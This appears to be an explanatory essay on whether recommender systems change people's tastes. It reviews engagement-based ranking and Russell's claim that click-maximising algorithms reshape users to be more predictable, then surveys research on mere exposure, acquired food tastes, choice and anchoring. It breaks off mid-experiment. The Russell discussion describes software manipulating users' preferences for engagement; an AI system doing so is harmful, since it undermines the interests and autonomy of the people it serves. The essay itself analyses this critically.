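# Do recommender systems change people's tastes, and what does that say about influence by AI?

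## What it means for a recommender to change someone's taste

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a person, such as the next video on TikTok, the films on a Netflix home page, the songs in a Spotify playlist, or the products an online shop shows beside the one just bought. Catalogues run to millions of items, too many for anyone to look through, so recommenders determine much of what people come across. It is harder to establish whether they also change what people like. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied this question, and AI safety researchers often use recommenders as an example of software that might do its job better by changing its users.

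### Prediction, and the data it produces

Most large recommenders rank items by predicted behaviour. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe the feed of one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. When someone asks for more videos, the software narrows a pool of billions to several million candidates. For each candidate it predicts how long this user will watch and how likely they are to like or share the video, and it combines the predictions into a score, roughly:

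score = w₁ × predicted viewing time + w₂ × predicted chance of a like + w₃ × predicted chance of a share + …

The company picks the weights to suit its business goals. The 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos go to the phone. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds.

The social network X ranks posts on the same principle. In xAI's *x-algorithm*, the published code for X's feed, a neural network predicts the probability that the user will like, reply to, repost or click on each post. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported when the code came out in January 2026 that these predictions had replaced the signals that programmers used to pick by hand.

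The predictions are based on records of past behaviour. A common technique, collaborative filtering, assumes that a user's preferences resemble those of people with similar behaviour or background. Platforms could also ask people what they like, such as through ratings, but according to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) the industry has largely dropped this because the answers predict behaviour less well. In economists' terms, recommenders rely on revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices, and neglect stated preferences, which people report. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out a weakness of revealed preferences: people can only choose among the options open to them, and on a feed the recommender sets those options.

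A recommender also generates its own training data. It makes recommendations, collects users' responses, and retrains on those responses (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, 2022). *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, 2017) uses "algorithmic confounding" for what happens when a platform models the responses as though its recommendations had not affected them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that the data can be biased even if users' preferences don't change. A system that never offers jazz gathers no evidence about jazz, so a mistaken low estimate of the user's interest can survive for years.

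When an engineer reports that a user's preferences have shifted, "preferences" may refer only to the record of what the user did. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) infers preferences from the mix of categories a person interacts with, and describes one reader whose preference for children's books drops sharply. The same drop could come from a parent whose child has grown up, even if the parent's own taste hasn't changed. *Textual User Taste* (2026), which studies written "taste profiles" for a large recommender, found that the profiles barely changed over seven days. But about 94% of the inputs hadn't changed either, and the paper leaves for future work how the profiles respond to real changes in preference.

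### Russell's claim and Freitas-Groff's question

The best-known statement that recommenders do change people is in *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He writes that social media algorithms typically aim to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. He says the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find items the user likes, because a platform can then supply items that the user will probably click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of these algorithms. In this passage Russell argues from incentives and reports no measurements of anyone's preferences.

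In April 2021 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff asked whether such measurements existed, in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that the systems of the time did. He reasoned that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be tiny compared with random noise and with the much easier gain from showing people what they already want to click. He also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them information. If a recommender introduces someone to a YouTube channel and they later click on many of its videos, they have only learned that the channel exists. Freitas-Groff read Russell as claiming that algorithms change what people want while their environment, including their information, stays constant.

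His doubt was about 2021 software, which has since changed. X's ranker, for example, is now built on the architecture of a large language model. But his standard is still the right one, and it separates three claims that Russell's passage conflates.

- The **consumption claim**: recommendations change what people watch, hear, read and buy.
- The **taste claim**: recommendations change what a person would choose or enjoy when the options, and the information about them, are the same as before.
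- The **incentive claim**: systems trained for engagement (measured use, such as clicks and viewing time) change people's tastes because doing so pays.

A recommender can change what people choose, change what they like, or be rewarded in training for changing people, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. A shop that moves chocolate to the till sells more of it without making anyone like it more. A radio station that picked songs at random might make listeners fond of a few of them, even if the station got no reward for doing so. Whether engagement training rewards changing people depends on how engineers set up the optimisation.

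Russell has since co-written a paper on measuring these shifts. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) starts from the premise that any recommender policy will have some influence on preferences. That is easy to accept, since almost any experience might influence them, so the remaining questions are how large the influence is and what to compare it with. The paper compares users' preferences under a recommender with how those preferences would have developed without it. It demonstrates the method on simulated users, so it offers a way to estimate the shift but no evidence of how far real people's preferences move.

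### A month of jazz

Suppose jazz makes up 5% of a listener's plays. A streaming service recommends jazz for a month, and the share rises to 20%. Suppose also that similar listeners who got no such recommendations stayed at 5%. The recommendations then caused this listener to play more jazz, but these figures don't show whether they changed the listener's taste.

Luo and colleagues use an identity that helps show why: items played = items recommended × conversion rate, where the conversion rate is the fraction of recommended items that the user plays. Suppose the listener plays 40% of recommended tracks, whether they are jazz or not. If the service raises jazz from 50 to 200 of every 1,000 tracks it recommends, jazz goes from 20 plays in 400 to 80 plays in 400. This accounts for the whole rise from 5% to 20% without any change in the listener's behavior. If jazz instead stays at 50 tracks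 in 1,000, the listener would have to play recommended jazz at 4.75 times the rate for other music for jazz to reach 20% of plays. Something other than supply must then have changed, though it need not be taste.

Five explanations could account for the rise, alone or mixed:

| Explanation | What changed during the month | Observation that would pick it out |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The share of jazz among the tracks on offer | The service restores the old mix and jazz drops back to 5% at once; the listener never favoured jazz over other offers |
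| New information | The listener knows of artists they had never heard of | A similar listener who reads about the same artists, without the month of plays, also starts choosing jazz |
| Habit | Opening the app after dinner now leads straight to the jazz playlist | Jazz continues in that setting even when the listener rates the tracks poorly, and falls away in a new setting |
| A real change in liking | Jazz gives more pleasure than it did | Ratings of unfamiliar, unlabelled jazz recordings rise over the month, and rise more than in a comparison group |
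| Better knowledge of an old taste | The system's estimate of the listener | Ratings of unlabelled jazz were already high on the first day and stay there |

Researchers need ratings of enjoyment from the start of the month to tell whether the listener's taste changed or was there already. A platform's logs can show what the service offered and what the listener played, liked or shared, but not how much the listener enjoyed the music. It also helps to check whether the listener keeps playing jazz after the recommendations stop, but this doesn't settle the question, because the listener might continue out of habit.

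The experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how much an existing taste might explain. For one week in spring 2022, the platform boosted short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost ran only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each user once one of these reminders had appeared. People in the boosted group used the app at night 14.75% more than the control group that week, and still 3.6% more eight weeks later. Their feeds also shifted towards games, anime, sports and other categories that go with an interest in celebrities. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had underestimated some users' interest in this material, and that their responses to the reminders corrected that estimate. Conversion rates also rose in almost every category, including those unrelated to celebrities, which Luo and colleagues attribute to a better choice of videos within each category.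 If that is right, a user can accept more of what a feed offers for weeks without any change in taste.

For people who saw a reminder because of the boost, the estimates imply a 93% rise in night use that week, which is a large effect to attribute to one clip of under thirty seconds. Nobody asked users what they enjoyed. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because it would repeat old viewing patterns and would not reshape the feed across 38 categories. That reasoning is fair for the feed's contents but weaker for the late nights, since a week of staying up could start a habit of late-night use.

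Sometimes the listener is as ignorant of the old taste as the system is. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer with fixed preferences that she has to discover by experience. In their equation, the pleasure from occasion t is

uₜ = α + xₜ·β + εₜ

where xₜ lists how much of each good she consumed, β is her true enjoyment of each, α is a baseline she knows and εₜ is noise. She estimates β from her history by ordinary least-squares regression and makes her choices by the estimate. β never moves. Her choices do, and to an onlooker she seems to be acquiring tastes.

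What a listener learns about her own tastes depends on how the provider combines goods. If every playlist holds equal parts jazz and piano ballads, and an evening of listening is worth 6 points above baseline, she can't tell how much of that came from the jazz and how much from the ballads. One evening of jazz alone would teach her more than another month of the mixture. In the model, she discovers her tastes more slowly when bundles follow the dominant pattern of past consumption, and faster when they break up familiar combinations.

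Under the taste claim, discovery of this kind counts as learning, because the listener enjoyed the music from the start. Distinguishing it from a real change in liking depends on which question she is asked. "How much do you like jazz?" measures her estimate of her taste, which would rise in both cases. "How much did you enjoy that track?" measures the enjoyment itself. If her tastes are fixed, her answers to the second question stay level, apart from noise, while her opinion of jazz rises to match them. If her liking is changing, those answers rise too.

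Habit is easy to mistake for liking because both lead people to repeat the same choice. According to Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), most modern accounts treat habitual responses as directly cued by context. *The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) separated habit from liking by giving 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn that was either an hour or seven days old. People who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema ate about 30 percentage points less of the box when it was stale. Those with a strong cinema-popcorn habit ate about 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale, though they too rated the stale popcorn lower. In a meeting room where music videos were playing, people with the same strong habit ate less of the stale popcorn than the fresh.

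The cinema result is weaker than it sounds. Strong-habit eaters in the cinema ate an estimated 10 points less of the stale popcorn than the fresh, with a standard error of 7, so the experiment didn't detect a difference but didn't rule one out either. The contrast between settings is better evidence, and it suggests testing whether the jazz listener still listens to jazz on a different device, in a different room or at a different hour.

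### Why political opinions are weaker evidence

Russell's own example is political extremism, but a political opinion mixes what someone wants with what they believe. A viewer who turns against a carbon tax after a month of videos may have stopped caring about the climate, or may have come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the tax will not cut emissions. In the second case, the viewer still wants the same things. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, in *Preference Change*, observe that most models of rational action assume preferences change only when beliefs do, and they build a model in which preferences can also change with no measurable change in belief. An experiment that changes people's opinions on a tax has shown influence, but it may have changed only their beliefs.

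Beliefs also affect how people respond to music, through reviews and reputation. An experimenter can remove most of this influence by playing the recording without a label, and the listener still hears nearly everything that bears on whether they enjoy it. An experimenter can't do the same with a carbon tax, because a voter can't sample the policy like a recording and has to rely on beliefs about it.

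Clicks on political posts are a poor guide even to a user's opinions. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. Users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, and the algorithmic feed was more likely to show them posts that conflicted with their values than posts that matched them. Someone whose feed fills up with one party's posts may therefore strongly oppose that party.

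## How repeated exposure creates liking, and how tastes are acquired

A recommender affects how often people come across the same song, face or brand. If repetition alone can make people like something, a recommender could change tastes without giving anyone new information. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), Robert Zajonc stated the version of this idea that psychologists have tested ever since: repeated exposure to a thing is enough by itself to improve a person's attitude towards it. By "mere" exposure he meant only that the person can perceive the thing, without being rewarded for looking or told anything about it.

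### Zajonc's experiments

Zajonc first gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites, such as "early" and "late", and asked which word in each pair meant something better. In 82% of the pairs, the word most students preferred was also more common in print. Other students liked common flowers and vegetables better than rare ones. Zajonc recognized that these results don't show that exposure causes liking, since growers may plant many roses because people like them.

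So Zajonc ran experiments in which he controlled the number of exposures. In the first, 72 students looked at unfamiliar words on cards, for about two seconds at a time, and read them aloud. Each student saw two of the words 25 times, two 10 times, two 5 times, two twice and two once, and didn't see two others until the end. Zajonc rotated the words among the students, so that one student's most familiar word was new to another and the result couldn't be due to some words sounding more pleasant. Then he told the students that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, how good each word's meaning was.

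He repeated the procedure with Chinese-like characters, which students only looked at, and with yearbook photographs of men. He asked the students how much they might like each man in the photographs.

| Items | Average rating with no exposure | Average rating after 25 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar words | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 |

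The midpoint of the scale is 3, so 25 exposures moved the average item from slightly bad to slightly good. Only the experiment with photographs measured liking directly, since participants in the other two judged what a word or character meant.

Ratings rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of exposures:

rating ≈ a + b × log(n)

where n is the number of exposures so far and a and b are constants. Going from 1 exposure to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. Zajonc used this to explain why two other psychologists had found no effect with ordinary English words. For someone who has already met a word 1,000 times, ten more exposures add less than half a percent of what a newcomer gains between the first exposure and the tenth. If music works the same way, a month of recommendations should do far more for an unknown band than for the Beatles.

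### How large the effect is, and whether it turns down

Robert Bornstein pooled 208 experiments in a 1989 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Exposure therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings (0.26 squared). The effect was stronger for complex items than for simple ones, and stronger when experimenters showed each item briefly and not too often. Gains often levelled off after about ten exposures.

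Matthew Montoya and colleagues returned to the question in 2017 with 268 curves from 81 articles. They estimated a slope and a bend for each curve, which amounts to fitting

liking = a + b·n − c·n²

With b and c both positive, liking rises at first, peaks at n = b/2c and then falls, so the curve looks like an upside-down U. This shape appeared for every kind of visual item tested, but not for sounds.

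An earlier set of music experiments complicates that exception. In *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004) presented 40 students with 15-second excerpts of orchestral music, playing each one 2, 8 or 32 times. Half the students had to name the lead instrument in each excerpt, so they listened closely. The other half heard the music quietly in the left ear while a story played in the right. These students had to press one button at every "the" and another at every "and", and count every "but".

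The close listeners liked the music more after two hearings and seemed to like it more again after eight, but by 32 hearings they rated it no higher than music they had never heard. Their average ratings ranged from 3.50 to 4.65 on a seven-point scale. The distracted listeners' ratings kept rising through 32 hearings. When plain sequences of piano notes replaced real music, repetition didn't change close listeners' ratings, but distracted listeners again liked the sequences more the more often they heard them, up to 64 times.

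So liking for sounds does eventually fall with repetition, at least when people attend to real music. A meta-analysis that averages attentive and inattentive listening together could easily hide the drop. The spacing of repetitions probably matters too. The close listeners heard all 84 excerpts in about 40 minutes, whereas people in another experiment heard unfamiliar pieces 28 times each over roughly four weeks, and their liking rose throughout, for the simplest and the most complex pieces alike.

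### Rival explanations

One family of theories explains this liking by fluency, the psychologists' term for ease of processing. A face or tune is easier to process the fifth time, and people like what is easy to process. In a more elaborate version, people notice the ease and mistake it for liking. They should be more likely to make that mistake when they don't remember the earlier exposures, because remembering them would give an obvious explanation for the ease.

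Some early results fitted this well. In a 1980 experiment that Szpunar and colleagues describe, people saw polygons for a thousandth of a second, five times each. Later they preferred the polygons they had seen to new ones 60% of the time, although they picked out the familiar one only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992), in *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect*, tested this directly and found that exposure had a larger effect when people had perceived the items without awareness.

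Later work has given the theory less support. Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, ran three experiments and found no effect for items that people couldn't recognise. *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation* reports more robust effects when participants accurately remembered how often they had seen each item, which is the reverse of what the mistaken-ease account predicts. In the six experiments of *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, liking grew more when people mentally rehearsed the items during exposure, even though rehearsal should make the exposures harder to forget.

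Zajonc favoured the explanation that liking grows as wariness fades. An unfamiliar thing might be dangerous, so animals and people approach it with some apprehension, which wears off when nothing bad happens. He measured the electrical conductance of people's skin, a sign of arousal, while they looked at unfamiliar words. The reaction to each word shrank with repetition and levelled out after seven or eight exposures. A later version of the theory predicts the upside-down U by adding boredom, which builds up more slowly than the comfort and eventually outweighs it. On this account, mere exposure does give people some information, because they learn that the thing is harmless.

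Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, proposed a third mechanism. In a typical experiment, the items that appear most often also stand out from the others, and people like what stands out. If so, an item's share of the exposures should matter more than the number of times it appears. They compared earlier experiments in which people had seen certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated those characters 0.77 when the other characters had appeared three times, 0.20 when some had appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when some had appeared 243 times.

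That comparison is between different studies with different participants, so Mrkva and Van Boven also ran an experiment that varied relative and absolute exposure separately. Relative exposure raised liking, but absolute exposure had no significant effect. Their theory also explains why, in Bornstein's data, exposure had a moderate effect when experimenters mixed many items together but no significant effect when they showed one item on its own.

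The salience theory also predicts that exposure pushes opinions away from neutral, because things that stand out provoke stronger reactions, both positive and negative. This effect adds to the liking that repetition creates when a person already likes something, but works against it when they dislike it. Repetition may then change nothing or increase the dislike.

### Experiments that found no effect

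Recent research has challenged the textbook claim that people like things more the more often they have seen them. Young (2022), in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues at Vanderbilt University, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 faces with varying numbers of repetitions, then rated those faces and 24 new ones. All four experiments found substantial evidence against any effect of repetition. The ratings did show a known preference for younger faces, so the method could detect differences. Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on a photograph, a reluctance that wouldn't apply to songs.

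Newer results are mixed. In *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference* (2024), two groups who had just meditated preferred faces they had seen before (4.60 to 4.28 and 4.64 to 4.26). The control group, the closest of the three to Zajonc's students, showed no preference (4.27 to 4.30). *The uncanny valley of familiarly unfamiliar voices* reports that students who heard recorded sentences liked voices more after eight repetitions. But they liked completely new voices more than those they had heard two or five times, a dip that is absent from Zajonc's logarithmic curve.

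*The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences* (Smith, 2025) found that repetition didn't increase liking for abstract paintings, and that three repetitions made people feel less moved by them. Smith argues that the personal memories and meanings a painting brings up probably outweigh any small gain from familiarity.

Some of the disagreement may come from whether people judge items while they look at them. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (2026) points out that participants in exposure experiments usually see the items first and rate them afterwards. When participants have to judge the same images repeatedly, their ratings tend to fall. Scrolling through a feed is closer to repeated judging, because people judge nearly everything as it appears.

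These results support the view that repeated exposure slightly increases liking, on average, for unfamiliar and fairly neutral things. They give little reason to expect this effect for every kind of item or audience.

### The argument over bad paintings

Most of these experiments used things few people care about, but in 2003 James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, tested whether exposure could explain why some paintings are famous. He chose 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, each pair by the same artist and on a similar subject. He and an assistant then counted how often each picture appeared in Cornell's library books, and found 4,232 appearances in 980 books. Adults preferred the more often reproduced picture in a pair nearly 60% of the time, even though they recognised very few of the pictures. Children aged six to nine, who had seen less Impressionism on posters and mugs,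 showed no such preference.

Adults might prefer the more common pictures because they can see which pictures are better and publishers reproduce those more often. Cutting's last study tried to rule this out. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed students pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, they saw the rarer picture of each pair four times and the more common one once. The 116 students who then chose between the pictures preferred the more common one only 48% of the time, compared with 57% in an earlier class that hadn't seen the slides.

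Eight seconds of viewing, spread over weeks, had apparently shifted choices by nine percentage points. Cutting compared two classes from different years and didn't assign students to them at random. Still, the test came 12 to 84 days after the slides, a far longer delay than in most laboratory work, so the result is some evidence that the effect can last.

Four philosophers, including Meskin and Moore, suspected that repeated exposure had increased liking in Cutting's experiment only because his pictures were all good. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* describes how they repeated the experiment with paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics despise. Over seven weeks of classes, students saw some of the paintings once and others several times. They then rated all 60 on a ten-point scale, as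 did a control group. The more often students had seen a Kinkade painting, the less they liked it.

Students' average liking for Millais rose after exposure, but the change wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that good art gains from repetition. Its finding is that liking for Kinkade fell. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* nevertheless quotes Matthew Kieran, one of the four researchers, as saying that students liked Millais more after exposure, and Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* interprets the published graph the same way.

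Meskin and colleagues conclude that people keep responding to artistic value, and that seeing a bad picture more often helps them notice its faults. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because it compares only two painters, who differ in fame, period and much else besides quality. The salience theory would also predict the fall in liking if students mildly disliked Kinkade's paintings to begin with, whatever their merits. Testing people who already enjoy Kinkade would help separate the two explanations. If exposure reveals faults, they should come to like his paintings less, and if it only strengthens reactions, they should like them more.

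In the same article, Meskin and colleagues say they considered using Armen Eloyan's deliberately crude paintings as bad art in a follow-up, but dropped the paintings because they were starting to like them. Excluding every bad picture that people come to like with exposure would bias such a test towards finding that exposure doesn't increase liking for bad art.

### Learning to like food

Food gives the clearest evidence that experience can turn indifference or dislike into enjoyment. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a paper about biased online content, cites young children's growing liking for fruit and vegetables as an established result of repeated exposure, and trials support that claim.

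Maier, Chabanet and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of repeated exposure on acceptance of initially disliked vegetables in 7-month old infants*, asked 49 mothers to pick a vegetable purée that their baby disliked and offer it every other day, eight times. The babies ate 39 grams on average at the first offering and 174 grams at the eighth, nearly as much as they ate of a purée they had liked from the start. Nine months later, 63% of the children were still eating and liking the vegetable. The trial had no comparison group of babies who weren't offered the disliked purée, so we can't rule out a general improvement in eating, but growing up seems unlikely to explain a fourfold rise in about two weeks.

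In *Increasing children's acceptance of vegetables*, Wardle, Cooke and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned the parents of 156 children aged two to six to offer their child a taste of one unpopular vegetable every day for 14 days, to receive nutritional advice, or to carry on as usual. Liking and consumption of the vegetable rose more in the daily-taste group than in either of the other groups. The comparison with the advice group separates the effect of eating the vegetable from the effect of telling parents about it.

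The effect of repeated exposure depends on the kind of exposure. In *What kind of exposure reduces children's food neophobia?* (1987), Birch, McPhee and colleagues had young children either look at unfamiliar fruits or taste them, up to 15 times. Looking at a fruit made the children prefer its appearance, but only tasting it made them prefer its taste. Someone who has scrolled past a hundred pictures of jazz albums has likewise seen the covers without hearing the music.

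Children also vary, so an average rise in intake does not mean that every child's taste changed. Caton, Blundell and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Eat Vegetables in Early Life*, combined data on 332 children from Britain, France and Denmark who had tried a new vegetable five to ten times. About 40% ate steadily more of it, 21% ate most of what they were given from the start, and 16% still ate almost nothing by the fifth attempt.

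### Pairing, pain and trained ears

Parents often try to get a child to like a food sooner by adding something the child already likes, and this kind of pairing can work. In *Conditioned enhancement of human's liking for flavor by pairing with sweetness*, Zellner, Rozin and colleagues (1983) gave adults unfamiliar teas, some with sugar and some without. Afterwards, people preferred the flavours they had tasted with sugar, even when the tea was unsweetened.

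A flavour may also gain from the calories that follow it, since the body registers the energy after the meal. Rats learn this readily. Results with people have been inconsistent enough for Martin Yeomans to call his 2012 review of them *Flavour-nutrient learning in humans: An elusive phenomenon?*

A taste for vegetables seems to come mostly from eating them repeatedly. In *Repetition counts* (2013), Caton, Ahern and colleagues offered 72 small children artichoke purée up to ten times, either plain, sweetened or with added calories. All three groups came to eat more plain artichoke, by about the same amount, and still ate more five weeks later.

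Psychologists use the term evaluative conditioning for the general version of pairing, in which a neutral thing appears together with something pleasant or unpleasant and takes on some of its value. Advertisers do this when they put a car in front of a beautiful coastline. *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) pooled 214 studies and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation. The effect was considerably larger in people who had noticed which things went together. This is evidence against the popular idea that people pick up likings from pairings they never notice, although it doesn't rule such cases out.

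A liking for chili pepper is harder to explain, because chili hurts. Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, studied American students and people in a village in the Mexican highlands, where children start with small amounts and come to like chili at about the age of five to eight. Chili lovers still feel the burn and enjoy it. Rozin and Schiller found only slight differences in sensitivity between people who ate a lot of chili and people who ate little.

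Chili is therefore about as clear an example of a changed taste as there is, because the sensation stays much the same while the person's response to it reverses. If people were only discovering what they had liked all along, as the consumer does in the model by Della Lena and colleagues, they would have enjoyed chili the first time they ate it.

Exposure alone doesn't seem to be enough. The village's dogs and pigs ate chili-laced scraps every day, but hardly any came to prefer them, according to the villagers and to Rozin and Schiller's tests. Paul Rozin's explanation is that people can enjoy a sensation of danger when they know they are safe, as they do on a roller coaster. Besides being exposed to chili, children in the village see their parents and older siblings enjoy it, and nobody presses them to eat it.

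Something similar happens with difficult music. Zajonc reviews a 1924 experiment in which students heard jazz and classical records once a week for 25 weeks. They came to like the classical records more, but their liking for jazz didn't change. He also mentions listeners who enjoyed Schoenberg and Hindemith more with repetition. He warns, though, that many of these early studies were loosely controlled. Teachers ran them in class, sometimes announced their own preferences first, and let students comment aloud.

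*Consonance and Pitch* (McLachlan, Marco and colleagues, 2013) describes a more recent experiment that used training instead of passive listening. People without musical training learned to match the pitches inside two-note chords. After ten sessions, they were better at hearing the pitches in the chords they had practised, and they found those chords less dissonant than chords they hadn't practised, whatever the tuning. PsyPost's *Psychological and neurobiological foundations of musical pleasure illuminated by new research* describes related work with music that was unfamiliar to both Chinese and American listeners. Exposure affected both groups similarly. The more often they had heard a melody, the more an unexpected note in it affected how much they liked it.

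### Liking what one has chosen

In all of these experiments someone else decided what people would see, hear or eat, but choosing may also affect what people like. Jack Brehm, in *Postdecision changes in the desirability of alternatives* (1956), asked 225 women students to rate household goods such as toasters, let each choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the goods again. The second time, they rated the chosen object higher and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this widening gap the spread of alternatives. The usual explanation was that people justify a difficult choice to themselves by changing what they think of the options.

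For half a century, hundreds of studies relied on versions of this design. Then Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that it can produce the result when nobody's preferences change at all. Ratings are imprecise. Suppose a student rates a toaster and a lamp at 5 each, but her steady liking is 5.5 for the toaster and 4.5 for the lamp. Her choice draws on her actual liking, so she will usually take the toaster. When she rates the two again, her ratings will on average land nearer the truth, at 5.5 and 4.5. The spread is then

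(5.5 − 5) − (4.5 − 5) = 1

Choices are imprecise too. If she takes the toaster only 80% of the time, the expected spread is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, still well above zero. Her choice reflected a preference that showed up in the second ratings but not in the first.

Chen and Risen tested this by having some participants rate the items twice before making their choice. The spread still appeared, even though the choice couldn't have influenced either rating.

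Researchers have since used that reversed order as a control, counting as real change only the extra spread found when people rate the options, choose, and then rate them again. Others have people make a choice that can't reflect their preferences, such as one between options they can't see. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies that avoid the flaw and found an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing does seem to change how much people like things, but by less than the older studies implied.

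People can also come to prefer something they only believe they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the picture of the face they had rejected. Many didn't notice the switch, gave reasons for choosing that face, and later came to prefer it.

### From the laboratory to a feed

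Some of these findings should apply fairly directly to recommenders. Zajonc's students saw each item for two seconds. On the short-video platform that Luo and colleagues studied, a typical user leaves most videos within five seconds. These brief views look like rejections in the platform's records, but each would count as a full exposure in the laboratory. Listening to music while working or cooking resembles the distracted listening in which students' liking kept rising. A later section covers the evidence from streaming records on repeated plays.

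A feed, however, usually repeats a performer, a style or a tune rather than the same video. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether exposure to some items also makes people like others of the same kind. In the four-week music experiment, the best predictor of liking a new piece was having listened to similar music before. This hints at such an effect, but the finding was a correlation, and people who already liked the style would have sought it out.

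This problem affects almost everything a platform can observe. *BRAND*, a database of brand ratings, reports a correlation of 0.73 between how familiar a brand is and how much people like it, nearly three times the average in Bornstein's experiments. People buy and seek out the brands they like, which makes those brands familiar. An experimenter prevents this by deciding at random who sees what, but a streaming service lets people choose and skip, so what they already like still affects what becomes familiar to them.

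Chen and Risen's objection also applies to platforms. If a listener picks one of two bands that the software rated equally and then plays it constantly, her choice may have made her fonder of it, or the software may have underestimated how much she already liked it, as Luo and colleagues concluded about the celebrity videos.

If Mrkva and Van Boven are right about salience, a recommender's effect on liking depends on how often it presents an item relative to others. Ten plays of a song would increase liking for it more in a playlist where every other song plays once than in one where the others also play ten times. Once a feed has narrowed to a single kind of material, more exposure might add little further liking for it, since it no longer stands out from anything else in the feed.

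The largest difference is that people already have opinions and can leave. If someone is hostile to a singer or a politician, the Kinkade result and the salience theory both suggest that more exposure may strengthen the dislike. If someone is merely unpersuaded, the food trials suggest that eight or ten tries might win them over. The mothers in the purée study kept offering the food after the baby had pushed the spoon away. Software that ranks items by predicted clicks and viewing time would count the first refusals against an item and offer something else, so it is least likely to give people, by accident, the tastes that take longest to acquire.

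## Laboratory experiments on displayed ratings and popularity

For years, many recommenders displayed a number beside each item they suggested, such as the star rating they predicted the user would give a film, or the number of other people who had bought it. Psychologists had reason to think these numbers would affect people's own ratings because of anchoring, the tendency for a judgement to shift towards a number seen beforehand.

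In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates leaned towards the number on the wheel, even though they could see it was random. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) found that mentioning even an absurd year, 1215 or 1992, shifted people's guesses about when Albert Einstein first visited the United States.

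These questions have right answers, and people who don't know them may rely on any number they see. Someone who has just watched a comedy already knows whether they laughed, so it was less obvious that anchoring would affect ratings of films and programmes.

### Predicted stars

Cosley, Lam and colleagues, in *Is seeing believing?* (2003), ran the first tests on MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota. In one experiment, users re-rated films they had rated before. They mostly repeated their earlier rating when the site showed no prediction, but moved towards a "prediction" set one point above or below it. Some switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad* (2003). Users rating a film for the first time also leaned towards the prediction, whether it was accurate or skewed. However, users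 noticed something was wrong when predictions were off, and were less satisfied with the system.

People re-rated films they remembered, perhaps vaguely. Someone who recalls a film as "three or four stars" might choose between the two based on the displayed rating. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, reduced this uncertainty by having people rate things they had just seen or read. A journal version of the three experiments, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, followed in 2013.

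In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. The researchers told most of them that a recommender system had predicted they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. They had made up both numbers and assigned them at random. Some viewers saw the number before the episode and some after it, but always before rating it. The researchers told another group that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative.

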